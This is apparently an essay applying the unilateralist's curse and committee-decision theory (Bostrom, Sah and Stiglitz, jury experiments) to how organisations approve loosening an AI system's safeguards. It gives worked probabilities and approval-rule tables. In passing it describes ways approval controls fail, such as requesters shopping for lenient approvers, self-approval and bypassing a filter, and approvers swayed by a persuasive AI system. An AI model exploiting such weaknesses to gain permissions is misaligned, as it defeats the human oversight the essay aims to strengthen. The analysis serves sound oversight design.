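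The model also assumes that people decide without seeing what anyone else does. Real staff treat a colleague's similar exception as a precedent, or become wary when they notice that nobody has granted one. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) analyses people who receive private information over time and also watch one another's choices. Even though they reason correctly, they may all keep making the same wrong choice, because each takes the others' choices as evidence. The safeguard stays in place if everyone wrongly refuses, but if everyone wrongly approves, the first mistake makes the next more likely and the calculation for repeated requests is too optimistic.

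Finally, the people in the model take their own estimates at face value. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that fully rational people wouldn't. One person's decision to act changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, in which case the others have probably judged the action harmful. Somebody who reasons this way will hesitate even when their own estimate is favourable, so p will be lower than the model implies.

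## Asking each person to hold back

The easiest remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to change how people use their access, without changing who has it. A company where forty people can let the AI system email outsiders could ask each of them to be warier of granting an exception, because thirty-nine others could have granted it and haven't. Bostrom and colleagues generalize this as the principle of conformity. Under this principle, someone who acts for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. The principle covers blocking a good action as well as taking a harmful one.

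People can follow the principle by sharing what they know before anyone decides, by correcting their own estimates, or by keeping their own opinion but letting the group decide.

### Sharing information

Sharing information works when people disagree because they know different things. If the person who wants to grant the exception hasn't heard that the system recently sent one customer's prices to another, a colleague can tell them, which may settle the disagreement. But consulting forty people takes time, and someone who can act alone may not know who the others are. Sometimes people disagree about whether to disclose the information at all. If an engineer finds a way around the filter, she can't ask all her colleagues whether to disclose it without telling them about it.

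People may also keep disagreeing once they all know the same facts. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people can't keep disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and each know what the others have concluded. But colleagues rarely start from the same assumptions. One may have lived through a data leak, while another has spent a year losing sales to slow approvals. Shared facts also don't guarantee good decisions. In an experiment that Koch and Penczynski describe, Charness, Levin and Schmeidler gave all the bidders in an auction the same public information, and the winner's curse still appeared.

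### Deferring without agreeing

Under a deference norm, someone who thinks the exception is a good idea can keep thinking so and arguing for it, but doesn't grant it unless the group agrees. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

Even an arbitrary norm helps. Suppose that, of the people able to grant an exception, only the tallest may do so. With five people and the harmful request from the model (V* = −1), the chance of a false approval falls from 58% to 16%, because the decision rests on one person's judgment instead of the most favourable of five. The tallest person is no wiser than the others and will wrongly refuse 16% of requests that are as good as this one is bad, which the five together would almost never have refused. But the rule removes the group's bias towards acting. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend it, since few people would accept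 it and it gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests following existing laws, rules or customs, provided the curse would disappear if everybody did. In the early 2000s, after some people feared that two published studies could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such information and seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have kept the most permissive editor from deciding for everyone. This norm fails when each institution covers only some of the people who can act. If every country follows its own law on geoengineering, the most permissive country decides, and the same happens with an AI system's safeguards if every department follows its own manager's rule on exceptions.

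If no suitable institution exists, people can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where researchers broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

A group can also hold a majority vote among those who could act. The median opinion then decides, so one person's extreme optimism has little effect. Limiting the vote to people with access to the filter's settings is convenient, because the company already has a list of them, but it may tilt the result toward switching the filter off. People who thought that nobody should ever do so had no reason to ask for access. Bostrom and colleagues raise this worry in general terms, and they also consider giving a vote to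 everyone the action would affect. They are less sure about including somebody who intends to act regardless of the result.

When there is no time for a vote, a person can imagine one and act only if they expect a majority to approve. An engineer facing a noisy alert at 3 a.m. can do this without waking anybody. People may overestimate how many others agree with them, so an imagined vote will sometimes pass when a real one would fail. The method still helps if the most optimistic people know they are more optimistic than most.

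### How far to correct an estimate

Someone who can't consult anyone can still correct their own estimate. Careful bidders do this at auctions by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the right correction for a case in which the true values of requests and people's errors both follow the standard normal distribution. Good and harmful requests are then equally common. Each person approves a request only if their estimate of its value is above a shared threshold T. The best threshold is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two people and about 1 for four.

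We can derive the figure for two people from the case of a person whose estimate is exactly T. If the threshold is right, approving and refusing must be equally good choices for this person, since otherwise a different threshold would do better.

The person's estimate is as unreliable as the starting assumption that requests are worth 0 on average, so their best guess of the true value is halfway between the two, at T/2. Approving makes a difference only if the colleague refuses, which happens when the colleague's estimate is below T. From the first person's point of view, the colleague's estimate also averages T/2, with a variance of 3/2, so it falls below T with probability Φ(T/√6). Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and φ is the height of its bell curve. A refusal is bad news about the request, and it lowers the person's best guess by φ(T/√6) / (√6 × Φ(T/√6)). The threshold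 is right when this reduction exactly uses up the original T/2, that is, when

(T/2)Φ(T/√6) = φ(T/√6)/√6

Solving this gives T ≈ 0.54.

With forty people, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 2.1, roughly twice the size of a typical error. If all forty used it, the chance that at least one approves the harmful request (V* = −1) would fall from 99.9% to under 4%. A request as beneficial as that one is harmful (V* = +1) would still be approved more than 99% of the time, because somebody would almost certainly overestimate its value enough to clear the threshold.

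Few people could do this in practice. They would need to know how many others can act and how large everyone's errors are, and they would have to trust the others to use the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues think the full calculation will usually be infeasible. Staff can still approximate it by demanding a stronger case for an exception when more people could grant it.

### Reasoning from being decisive

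People can apply the same reasoning without the mathematics. A person's choice changes the outcome only if everyone else refuses to make the exception, so they should assume everyone else has refused and ask whether the exception still looks like a good idea.

Suppose fifteen people independently judge whether a request is good or harmful, when both are equally likely. Each person is right 75% of the time, and approving a harmful request is as bad as refusing a good one. If everyone acts on their own opinion, one person's approval decides the outcome only when the other fourteen think the request is harmful. The one favourable opinion cancels one of the fourteen, and the other thirteen make the odds about 1.6 million to one that the request is harmful. So the person should refuse.

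But everyone can reason this way. If all fifteen refuse whatever they think, nobody can infer a colleague's opinion from a refusal. The person then has only their own opinion to go on, which is 75% reliable and favours approving.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer resolved this circularity in their 1998 work on juries. In equilibrium, a person with a favourable opinion approves only some of the time, about 15% with these numbers. Most of the fourteen colleagues would then refuse even with a favourable opinion, so their refusals are weak evidence. Together, the refusals count three to one against the request, which exactly cancels the person's own opinion, so nobody can do better by approving more or less often. Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a note to their 2013 version and add that people should act on a favourable opinion less often as the group grows.

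| How the fifteen people decide | Chance of approving a harmful request | Chance of missing a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own opinion | 98.7% | Almost 0% |
| Each reasons from being decisive | 43% | 18% |
| The tallest decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational people do much better than naive ones here, but they still get 30% of requests wrong, which is worse than letting the tallest person decide every request. Adding people wouldn't help, because the chance of approving a harmful request stays at about 42% however many join.

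The fifteen have enough information between them to be right 98% of the time, but they have no way to combine it. Without talking, a person can reveal a favourable opinion only by approving, and a single approval decides the outcome. The forty people using a threshold did better because their opinions came in degrees, so someone with overwhelming evidence could act on it while everyone else held back. That works only if the people who feel surest have the best evidence, and in an office the most enthusiastic person may just be overconfident.

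### Whether people make the correction

Economists have tested this kind of reasoning for over forty years, mostly with auctions in which bidders risk the winner's curse. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) ran the jar auction that Thaler recommends with MBA students at Boston University. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. A bidder who allowed for the curse would have bid less when there were more rivals, but the students' bids did not change significantly with the number of rivals, which ranged from a handful to about 25.

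Those students didn't learn how they had done until the end. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) surveys experiments in which bidders saw the true value and everyone's bids after each auction. Each bidder received a private estimate of the value with a known maximum error, so they could always work out a bid that couldn't lose money. Winners still lost $2.57 on average in the first nine auctions, while fully rational bidders would have made $1.90. About 40% of participants went bankrupt. Professional bidders from the construction industry also fell for the winner's curse.

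Experience helped bidders avoid losses in small groups but not in large ones. Bidders who had taken part in an earlier experiment made $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four, but lost $0.54 in groups of six or seven. They had learned to bid cautiously in small groups without learning why, and they bid more aggressively against more rivals when they should have bid more cautiously. Similarly, staff who have learned to be careful in a team of four may not become more careful when the company gives forty people the same access.

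One intervention in these experiments did reduce overbidding. When the experimenters announced the lowest private estimate to everyone in the larger groups, the seller's revenue fell by $1.79 per auction, although it would have risen by $1.78 if bidders had been rational. Kagel and Levin attribute the fall to the most optimistic bidders reconsidering after the announcement. A company could easily do something similar by showing anyone about to grant an exception what their most worried colleague thinks of it.

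In the "acquiring a company" game, a buyer bids for a firm whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The firm is worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any bid that covers it. People typically bid between 50 and 75, reasoning that the firm is worth 50 on average and therefore 75 to them. But the owner accepts a bid of 60 only if the firm is worth 60 or less, so the buyer gets a firm worth, on average, 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer. Every positive bid loses money on average, so the best bid is 0.

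People still overbid when there is no owner to misjudge. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) had participants make a bid and then pick one of 100 face-down cards, with the same payoffs as before. Among people who had brief instructions and started with this game, only 7.5% of bids were 0. The share rose to 40% among people who had fuller instructions and had first practised on a game with only two card values. Charness and Levin then offered other people the choices in the two-value game as plain lotteries, so they didn't have to work out what a successful bid would imply, and about 80% chose correctly.

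People might also overbid because they enjoy winning. Average bids from an experiment by Holt and Sherman, reproduced in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), make this unlikely. When winning was bad news about the item, people bid 3.78 when they should have bid about 3. When overlooking what winning revealed should have made people bid too little, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1. When winning revealed nothing, they bid 2.03, very close to the correct bid of 2.

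So most people can handle the decisive case once someone points it out, but they rarely think of it themselves. A general warning about the curse will probably do less good than a direct question on the approval form, such as "If everyone else who could approve this had refused, would you still approve it?" The wording may matter too. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Ngangoué and Schotter found that people consistently overbid when judging an item's value but did much better when judging a probability. It may therefore help to ask staff how likely an exception is to do harm, as well as whether it is a good idea.

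Experienced people may need the question most when the request is unusual. Charness and Levin cite work by Harrison and List in which experienced bidders largely avoided the winner's curse in familiar roles but often suffered from it in unfamiliar ones.

### Games in which the keenest player decides

There seems to be no laboratory test of the unilateralist's curse itself, in which people share a goal, disagree about the facts and can each act for the whole group. Auction experiments differ because bidders want a bargain for themselves. The closest experiments are games modelled on geoengineering.

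In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues put students into groups of six two-person teams. Each team had an ideal total of 2, 6 or 10. It chose how much to contribute to the group's total, and lost more money the further that total was from its ideal. The best total for the group was 6, but the average was 9.8, close to the 10 that the keenest teams wanted. Groups earned 82% of what they could have earned.

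In another version, teams could also cancel each other's contributions. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but earnings dropped to 34% of the maximum. Teams spent money undoing each other's work, and the total swung so widely from round to round that it was rarely at that level. A company that lets anyone grant an exception and anyone else revoke it could have similar problems.

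Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) tested an arrangement even closer to sole authority in *Solar Geoengineering, Free‑Driving and Conflict*. In one treatment, the highest choice in a group of three set the level for everybody. The best level was again 6, but the level set averaged 9.48. The player who wanted the highest level chose 9.11 on average, despite knowing that the other two wanted much less.

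These results confirm that the keenest player largely decides the outcome, but they are weak evidence on whether an appeal to the common good would work. The players wanted different things and earned more by getting their own way, whereas staff who disagree about an exception may want the same thing. In *Governing climate geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023) tested one form of persuasion by letting players pay each other to hold back. The payments had only a modest effect, especially in larger groups, though a structured agreement worked better than one-to-one deals. That is some reason to give staff a set procedure for consulting each other instead of leaving them to arrange it themselves.

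### The case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history poses a problem for their principle, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. In the 2013 version, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes around the Sun.

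They offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget a larger number who failed. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse did some good by offsetting that deference. Or humanity may have been lucky. Luck seems unlikely to last for centuries, but if all the mavericks were in effect making the same bet on science and innovation, that bet only had to succeed once.

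If the mavericks were lucky, people today should hold back more, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, and people are still too deferential, holding back will make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other. A hospital whose staff already fail to act on good requests for fear of blame should deal with that fear before it asks them for more restraint.

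Whistleblowing is a harder case. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with clearance to read them presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, so Ellsberg would have lost an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have favoured the leak. Ellsberg could then have won, but so could anyone else who was free to choose the voters.

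The 2013 version adds that a deference norm can help a bad group stick together. If each boss in a mafia cartel leaves when he sees fit, the cartel may collapse, which benefits society. An organisation can avoid much of this problem by applying the norm only to loosening safeguards, so that one person can still report a danger or stop the system.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more broadly, citing examples such as Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that conformity, loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything already hold people back, and that a general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle to progress. When an action is dangerous, as with weapons technology, the essay says that people already understand the danger and that anyone who objects should point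 to specific harms instead of a vague rule.

The examples of Petrov, Semmelweis, Schindler and Tubman don't support letting people loosen safeguards alone, though the worry about needless obstacles is fair. Petrov, a Soviet officer, treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm, and Semmelweis made doctors disinfect their hands, so both added caution. Schindler and Tubman saved people from Nazism and slavery, and their opponents were not colleagues who honestly disagreed with them about the common good. Inside a company, deadlines and noisy alerts often push people towards loosening safeguards. Arguing about specific harms is good advice, but it doesn't remove the curse, because the person who most underestimates those harms is the one who acts.

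Some commenters replied that modern technology can have irreversible effects, which makes the past success of mavericks a weaker guide. Another pointed out that agreement is better evidence when people think independently, so a group that discourages dissent loses information. This commenter advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' own slogan.

### Institutions that already manage the problem

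Armstrong accepts the theory but doubts that it matters everywhere. Most cities could probably afford to start cooling the planet, yet it is hard to imagine one doing so over the whole world's objections, because countries settle such questions through long negotiations. Governments created these negotiations to solve coordination problems, but people also have to share information and compare estimates during them. Market economies even depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. Most of these ideas fail, but society gains from letting people try them.

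Armstrong singles out poorly regulated areas and new technologies, as well as very large, rare harms. Governments in the 1920s could not catch the harm from leaded petrol, so its designer should have taken more care than someone whose mistakes a regulator would catch. Scientists who altered flu viruses in risky ways relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, which suit ordinary research better than work that might cause a pandemic. Armstrong also thinks large technology companies should worry more than small ones, because they can release a popular product to so many people at once that regulators will struggle to withdraw it. In 2016 he named future AI as an area with all three problems.

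His argument is a reason to ask, for each safeguard, what would catch one person's mistake. The answer has to describe what happens in practice, since a formal review didn't catch the change to Grok's prompt in February 2025.

### When a norm is enough

People can follow a norm of holding back only if they notice that they are making a decision. In the worked inventory, 22 of the 40 people could let the system email outsiders only by approving a coding agent's request, and they may not notice that they are doing this. If the other 18 follow the norm perfectly and these 22 each still have a 2% chance of a false approval, the risk of at least one false approval falls only from 55% to 36%.

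The risk also depends on who ignores the norm. If 36 of the forty leave the decision to a group that refuses the harmful request, and four keep acting on their own opinion, the risk is 8%. But people who ignore a request for restraint are probably more confident than average, and may be more lenient too. If each of those four has a 12.5% chance of a false approval, the risk is 41%.

People who sincerely resolve to hold back can still change their minds. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and that sharing the idea was now in the public interest. He told his colleagues, and according to Bostrom et al. this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Similarly, an engineer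 who has resolved never to bypass the filter alone may come to think, during an outage, that this case is different.

A norm is therefore most likely to be enough when only a few people can act, they know who the others are, they can easily undo a mistake, and asking the group takes only minutes. Muting a noisy alert in a team of four might meet all these conditions. Giving the system a password to the payments database wouldn't, because the money may be gone before anyone objects.

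An organisation can check whether its norm is working by asking anyone who loosens a safeguard alone to record how they expected a vote to go, and by occasionally holding the vote. If people nearly always expect to win and often lose, they are using the imagined vote to justify what they had already decided. Other bad signs are colleagues learning about exceptions only afterwards, one person granting what another has just refused, and the same few names recurring in the log. Too much restraint is harder to spot because it doesn't appear in the log. The organisation would have to look for good requests that have waited for weeks, and ask staff whether they have stopped making such requests.

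## Requiring several people to agree

A company that can't count on everyone to hold back can require a second person to approve each loosening. Two people are less likely than one to approve a harmful request, but also more likely to reject a good one, because either can block it. The size of both effects depends on how many people must agree and whose agreement counts.

### Two reviewers

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Sah and Stiglitz worked out the simplest case as part of a comparison of market and centrally planned economies. Two people review a project, and each approves it with probability p. If either can accept it alone, a project that the first rejects can still go to the second, so it passes with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). If both must accept it, it passes with probability p². Letting either person accept a project therefore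 admits more bad projects, while requiring both to agree turns away more good ones.

Suppose two reviewers each independently approve 2% of harmful requests and 80% of good ones. If either can grant an exception alone, about 4% of harmful requests and 96% of good ones get through. If both must agree, the figures are 0.04% and 64%. Requiring agreement therefore cuts harmful approvals about a hundredfold, but it also blocks a third of the good exceptions that one reviewer alone could have granted.

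The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree. Sah and Stiglitz therefore reduce the choice to whether a request that one reviewer approves and the other refuses is worth granting on average. With these numbers, the reviewers disagree about 32% of good requests but only 3.9% of harmful ones. If good and harmful requests are equally common, a disputed request is about eight times as likely to be good as harmful. The company should then require both approvals only if a false approval does more than about eight times as much harm as a false refusal. If only one request in twenty is harmful, the false approval has to do about 155 times as much harm.

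Muting an alert probably doesn't reach that figure, but switching off a filter on questions about making poisons easily could. So it makes little sense to require two approvals for every change or for none.

### Larger groups

Under a k-of-n rule, a loosening needs approval from at least k of n people. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the probability that a request passes when the n people judge independently:

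P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Each term is the probability that exactly j people approve, and the sum is the probability that at least k do. When k is 1, this is the earlier formula for sole authority, and when k equals n, it is p^n.

The table applies the formula to the team of forty and to smaller panels of approvers whom the company has named in advance. Each person has a 2% chance of approving a harmful request and an 80% chance of approving a good one.

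| Rule | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of forty | 55% | Almost 100% |
| Any two of forty | 19% | Almost 100% |
| Any three of forty | 4.6% | Almost 100% |
| One named approver | 2% | 80% |
| Both of two named approvers | 0.04% | 64% |
| Two of three named approvers | 0.12% | 90% |
| Three of five named approvers | 0.008% | 94% |
| All five named approvers | 3 in a billion | 33% |

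A majority vote of five named approvers blocks more harmful requests and grants more good ones than two approvers who must both agree, but it takes up more people's time. Three named approvers, any two of whom can approve a request, are a reasonable compromise. They grant 90% of good requests, and the company can still make decisions when one of them is on holiday.

### Letting requesters choose their approvers

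Requiring approval from two named people lets through 0.04% of harmful requests, while accepting approval from any two of forty people lets through 19%, nearly 500 times as many. Forty people form 780 possible pairs, and a requester who may ask anyone can keep asking until two of them agree.

Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 paper shows how the risk grows as more people are able to approve a request. Adding a person to the pool changes the outcome only if the requester is exactly one approval short and that person approves. A larger pool therefore always raises the chance of approval, for harmful and good requests alike. If two approvals are needed, a pool of three people lets through 0.12% of harmful requests, a pool of ten 1.6%, and a pool of twenty 6%.

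Requesters also learn who is likely to approve. Suppose, as before, that 35 of the forty people are strict and five are lenient, and that each lenient person has a 12.5% chance of approving a harmful request. A requester who asks only those five has a 12% chance of getting two approvals. Asking all forty raises the chance only to 19% and takes far more effort. Even an honest requester might do this, since it is natural to ask colleagues who have been helpful before.

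The protection almost disappears if the requester's own approval counts. If one of the forty already favours a harmful exception and needs one more approval from the other thirty-nine, the chance of getting it is 55%. That's the same risk as when any of the forty could act alone. Many code-review rules work this way, because the author of a change needs only one colleague's approval and often picks the colleague. Amazon's peer-review rule may have the same weakness, since Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer.

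A company can prevent this by naming the approvers, excluding the requester, and recording refusals where the other approvers can see them. A refusal should be final unless the requester has new information. The system also has to reject any change that lacks the required approvals, or people can bypass the rule.

Some right of appeal is still useful, because named approvers turn down many good requests. Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 paper analyses arrangements in which any of several groups can accept a project, but only if everyone in that group agrees. If a request refused by one fixed pair can go to a second, 87% of good requests pass instead of 64%, while harmful approvals rise only from 0.04% to 0.08%. The requester can't combine one approval from each pair. But as the number of groups grows, the chance of approval approaches certainty for every project, good or bad, so the company has to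 limit the number of appeals.

The size of the panel can also change over time. Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should require more approvals, although the number of approvals should rise by less than the number of members. If a company expands its panel from five people to fifteen and still requires two approvals, it has loosened the safeguard without changing the written rule. Adding approvers should therefore require the same agreement as any other loosening.

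### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem covers majority votes between two options. It assumes that members all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, that their errors are independent, and that they vote for the option they believe is correct. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time in a group of three and 90% of the time in a group of five.

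The condition that people are right more than half the time has to hold separately for good and harmful requests. The approvers in the table meet it, since they are right about 98% of harmful requests and 80% of good ones. If they were so cautious that each approved only 40% of good requests, a majority of five would approve 32%, fewer than one person deciding alone would.

The theorem also works in reverse, so a majority vote makes a mistake more likely when most people overlook a danger. In Anthropic's coding study, about 86% of testers let a dangerous command through. If five people like them judged it independently and the majority decided, they would approve it 98% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would lower that to 48%, which is still far from safe. A majority vote is therefore a poor defence against requests that fool most people, such as approvals that look routine.

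Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Two approvers who share a source of error can both be wrong far more often than the 0.04% of the time expected if their errors were independent, especially if both have taken advice from the same persuasive AI system.

### Matching the rule to the cost of each mistake

For a panel of fixed size, raising k, the number of approvals required, reduces false approvals and increases false refusals. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) show that the benefit rises to a single peak as k increases and then falls. A company can therefore find the best rule by raising k one step at a time and stopping at the first value where requests with exactly k approvals are worth granting on average.

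A simple majority is best when the expected gain from granting every good request equals the expected loss from granting every harmful one, and people are as likely to approve a harmful request as to refuse a good one. If harmful requests do more damage or are more common, or if people approve too readily, the company may need more than a majority. If people mostly err by refusing, fewer approvals may be enough.

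If a company has five named approvers with the same error rates as before, and one request in twenty is harmful, the best rule depends on how bad a false approval is compared with a false refusal.

| Approvals needed from five | Cost of a false approval, as a multiple of the cost of a false refusal |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 to about 260 |
| 3 | 260 to about 51,000 |
| 4 | 51,000 to about 10 million |
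| 5 | More than about 10 million |

If a good exception is worth $1,000 to the company and a harmful one costs $100,000, the ratio is 100 and two approvals are enough. For a password to the payments database, where a mistake might cost $5 million, the ratio is 5,000 and the company should require three. With only two, the expected losses from harmful requests would slightly exceed the gains from good ones.

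The higher rows shouldn't be taken literally, because they are calculated as if five colleagues made completely independent mistakes. But the table shows that requiring unanimity blocks many legitimate requests. Unanimity makes sense only if a false approval would be catastrophic, or if the approvers are much worse at recognising harmful requests than the ones modelled here.

Large companies have sometimes required far more agreement than this. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) mentions that proposals for new products at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before reaching the chief executive. Even if each reviewer approved 98% of good proposals, fewer than half would pass 40 independent reviews. IBM once had a "nonconcur policy" that let any department veto a project started anywhere in the firm.

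### The debate about unanimity

Requiring unanimity may protect less well than it seems to, even when a false approval would be catastrophic. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found that juries that must be unanimous to convict may both convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones than juries that decide by majority.

If everyone must approve a loosening, one person's refusal changes the outcome only when everybody else approves. Someone who has doubts may therefore reason that their colleagues probably know something they don't, and approve anyway. If the others reason the same way, their approvals are much weaker evidence than they appear to be. When each person can loosen a safeguard alone, considering only the cases where their own choice matters makes people hold back instead.

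The table shows the chance that a group unanimously approves a harmful request when each member is right 75% of the time. It assumes that good and harmful requests are equally common and that approving a harmful request is as bad as refusing a good one.

| People who must all agree | If each acts on their own opinion | If each reasons from being decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 14% |
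| 15 | About 1 in a billion | 18% |

In the group of fifteen, a person who thinks the request is harmful still approves it about 85% of the time. The group also refuses 43% of good requests, because one person acting on their doubts is enough to block a request. A majority vote among the same fifteen would get 1.7% of requests wrong in either direction. Adding people to the group that must agree unanimously makes false approvals slightly more common, and they level off at about 19%. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the name "Jury Paradox" for the fact that the chance of a false approval never falls to zero.

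Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that this model omits two features of real juries: jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal. Coughlan showed that, under fairly general conditions, either feature makes it reasonable for jurors to vote according to their own view of the evidence. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

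Mistrials help because they make a juror's vote decisive both when all the others vote to convict and when they all vote to acquit. In either case, a dissenting vote causes a mistrial, so being decisive no longer implies that the others all think the defendant is guilty. Most American criminal trials work this way. Povilonis (2026) explains in *Nonunanimous Aquittals* that 49 states require a unanimous jury both to convict and to acquit in serious cases. Oregon appears to be the exception, since it allows ten of twelve jurors to acquit.

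Coughlan's argument about mistrials doesn't apply to most approval panels. When one approver refuses a loosening, the safeguard stays in place, which amounts to an acquittal. A company could copy the mistrial by sending every divided case to a fresh panel, but that would take a lot of people's time and give requesters another chance at approval.

The argument about communication is more useful. If approvers honestly tell each other what they know before voting, nobody has to guess what a colleague's approval implies. But Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, note that in the standard model, Coughlan found that honest discussion breaks down if members might still disagree after sharing everything they know. For instance, a security manager who wants stronger proof than the sales manager does might keep quiet about evidence in favour of an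 exception. Deimen and colleagues' own model lets pieces of evidence support one another when they fit together, so committee members can often share everything honestly even if they may disagree afterwards.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. They put people into groups of three or six and varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to the theory, groups that needed unanimity wrongly convicted less often than groups that needed a majority, because enough people still voted according to their own information.

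Discussion may explain part of unanimity's effect on real juries. *Informing reform*, an article on Scottish law, describes a mock-jury experiment by Ormston and colleagues, who showed people a video of a rape or assault case. Jurors who needed only a simple majority were more likely to favour a guilty verdict than those who needed unanimity, but only after they had deliberated. The juries that needed unanimity also deliberated for longer.

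This suggests that each member of an approval panel should write down a judgment before hearing anyone else's, and that the panel should then discuss the request and vote. Writing the judgments first keeps the approvers' errors as independent as possible, and the discussion saves them from having to guess what the others know. Approvers should also be told plainly that their job is to refuse any request they think is harmful, however confident the others seem.

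### How second checks work in practice

Csaszar tested Sah and Stiglitz's model on 153,457 stock purchases by 609 mutual funds between 2004 and 2007. Some funds let each of several managers buy stocks alone, while others required the managers to agree. Csaszar counted a mistake when a fund bought a stock that then did worse than the average stock it could have bought, and a missed opportunity when a fund didn't buy a stock that did better than that average. Csaszar measured each fund against 100,000 randomly generated portfolios to make the scores comparable.

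The results fit the model. Funds whose managers could act alone bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, compared with 16 for funds whose managers had to agree. They also scored worse on bad purchases (0.28 against 0.10, where a higher score means more error) and better on missed opportunities (−0.28 against −0.12). Funds with a single manager fell in between.

But the two kinds of error added up to about the same total in every kind of fund. Requiring agreement changed which mistakes the funds made without making them better at picking stocks. Stock prices are very hard to predict, and people who can barely tell good choices from bad ones gain little by combining their judgments. The same may be true of approvers who don't understand what an AI system will do with a new permission. Requiring a second approval would then make the company more cautious but no better at judging which permissions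 to grant.

The effect also disappeared when funds sold stocks. Managers told Csaszar that they thought carefully about purchases, but that sales were often semiautomatic, triggered by a falling price or tax considerations. A rule about who must agree could not affect sales that nobody was really deciding on.

Hospitals have long used second checks, particularly when giving medicines to children. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of these, hospital policy required a second nurse to check the medicine independently, without hearing from the first nurse what it was supposed to be. A second nurse checked 93.5% of those doses, but did so independently for only 36, or 1%. In nearly all the other checks, the first nurse shared some of the information the second was meant to verify.

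These checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. The observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a complete double check and 71 per 100 without one. Many of the errors were minor departures from instructions, and the comparison group was small because nurses rarely skipped the check. The hospital's second checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

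The observers also found that when a second check was optional, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses when they chose to double-check and 37 when they didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards. Less experienced nurses asked for these checks more often, which suggests that they asked because they felt unsure. A nurse with a real question may get more from a colleague than one who is completing a required step. But because the nurses chose which doses to check, the checks may not have caused the whole gap.

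A small simulation gives more direct evidence that a second person can help. Researchers planted errors in a medication task and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to check either together or individually. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked found the errors, compared with two of the 22 in the other group. Still, two thirds of the pairs who double-checked missed them.

Software companies very widely use code review as a second check, and research generally finds that it helps when reviewers take part properly. Doğan cites a study by McIntosh and colleagues in which changes with little reviewer participation were more likely to have defects after release. Thompson and Wagner examined 3,126 GitHub projects and found fewer later problems and security bugs where more changes had been reviewed and more people took part. Well-run projects probably also have better programmers, so some of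 the difference may have nothing to do with review.

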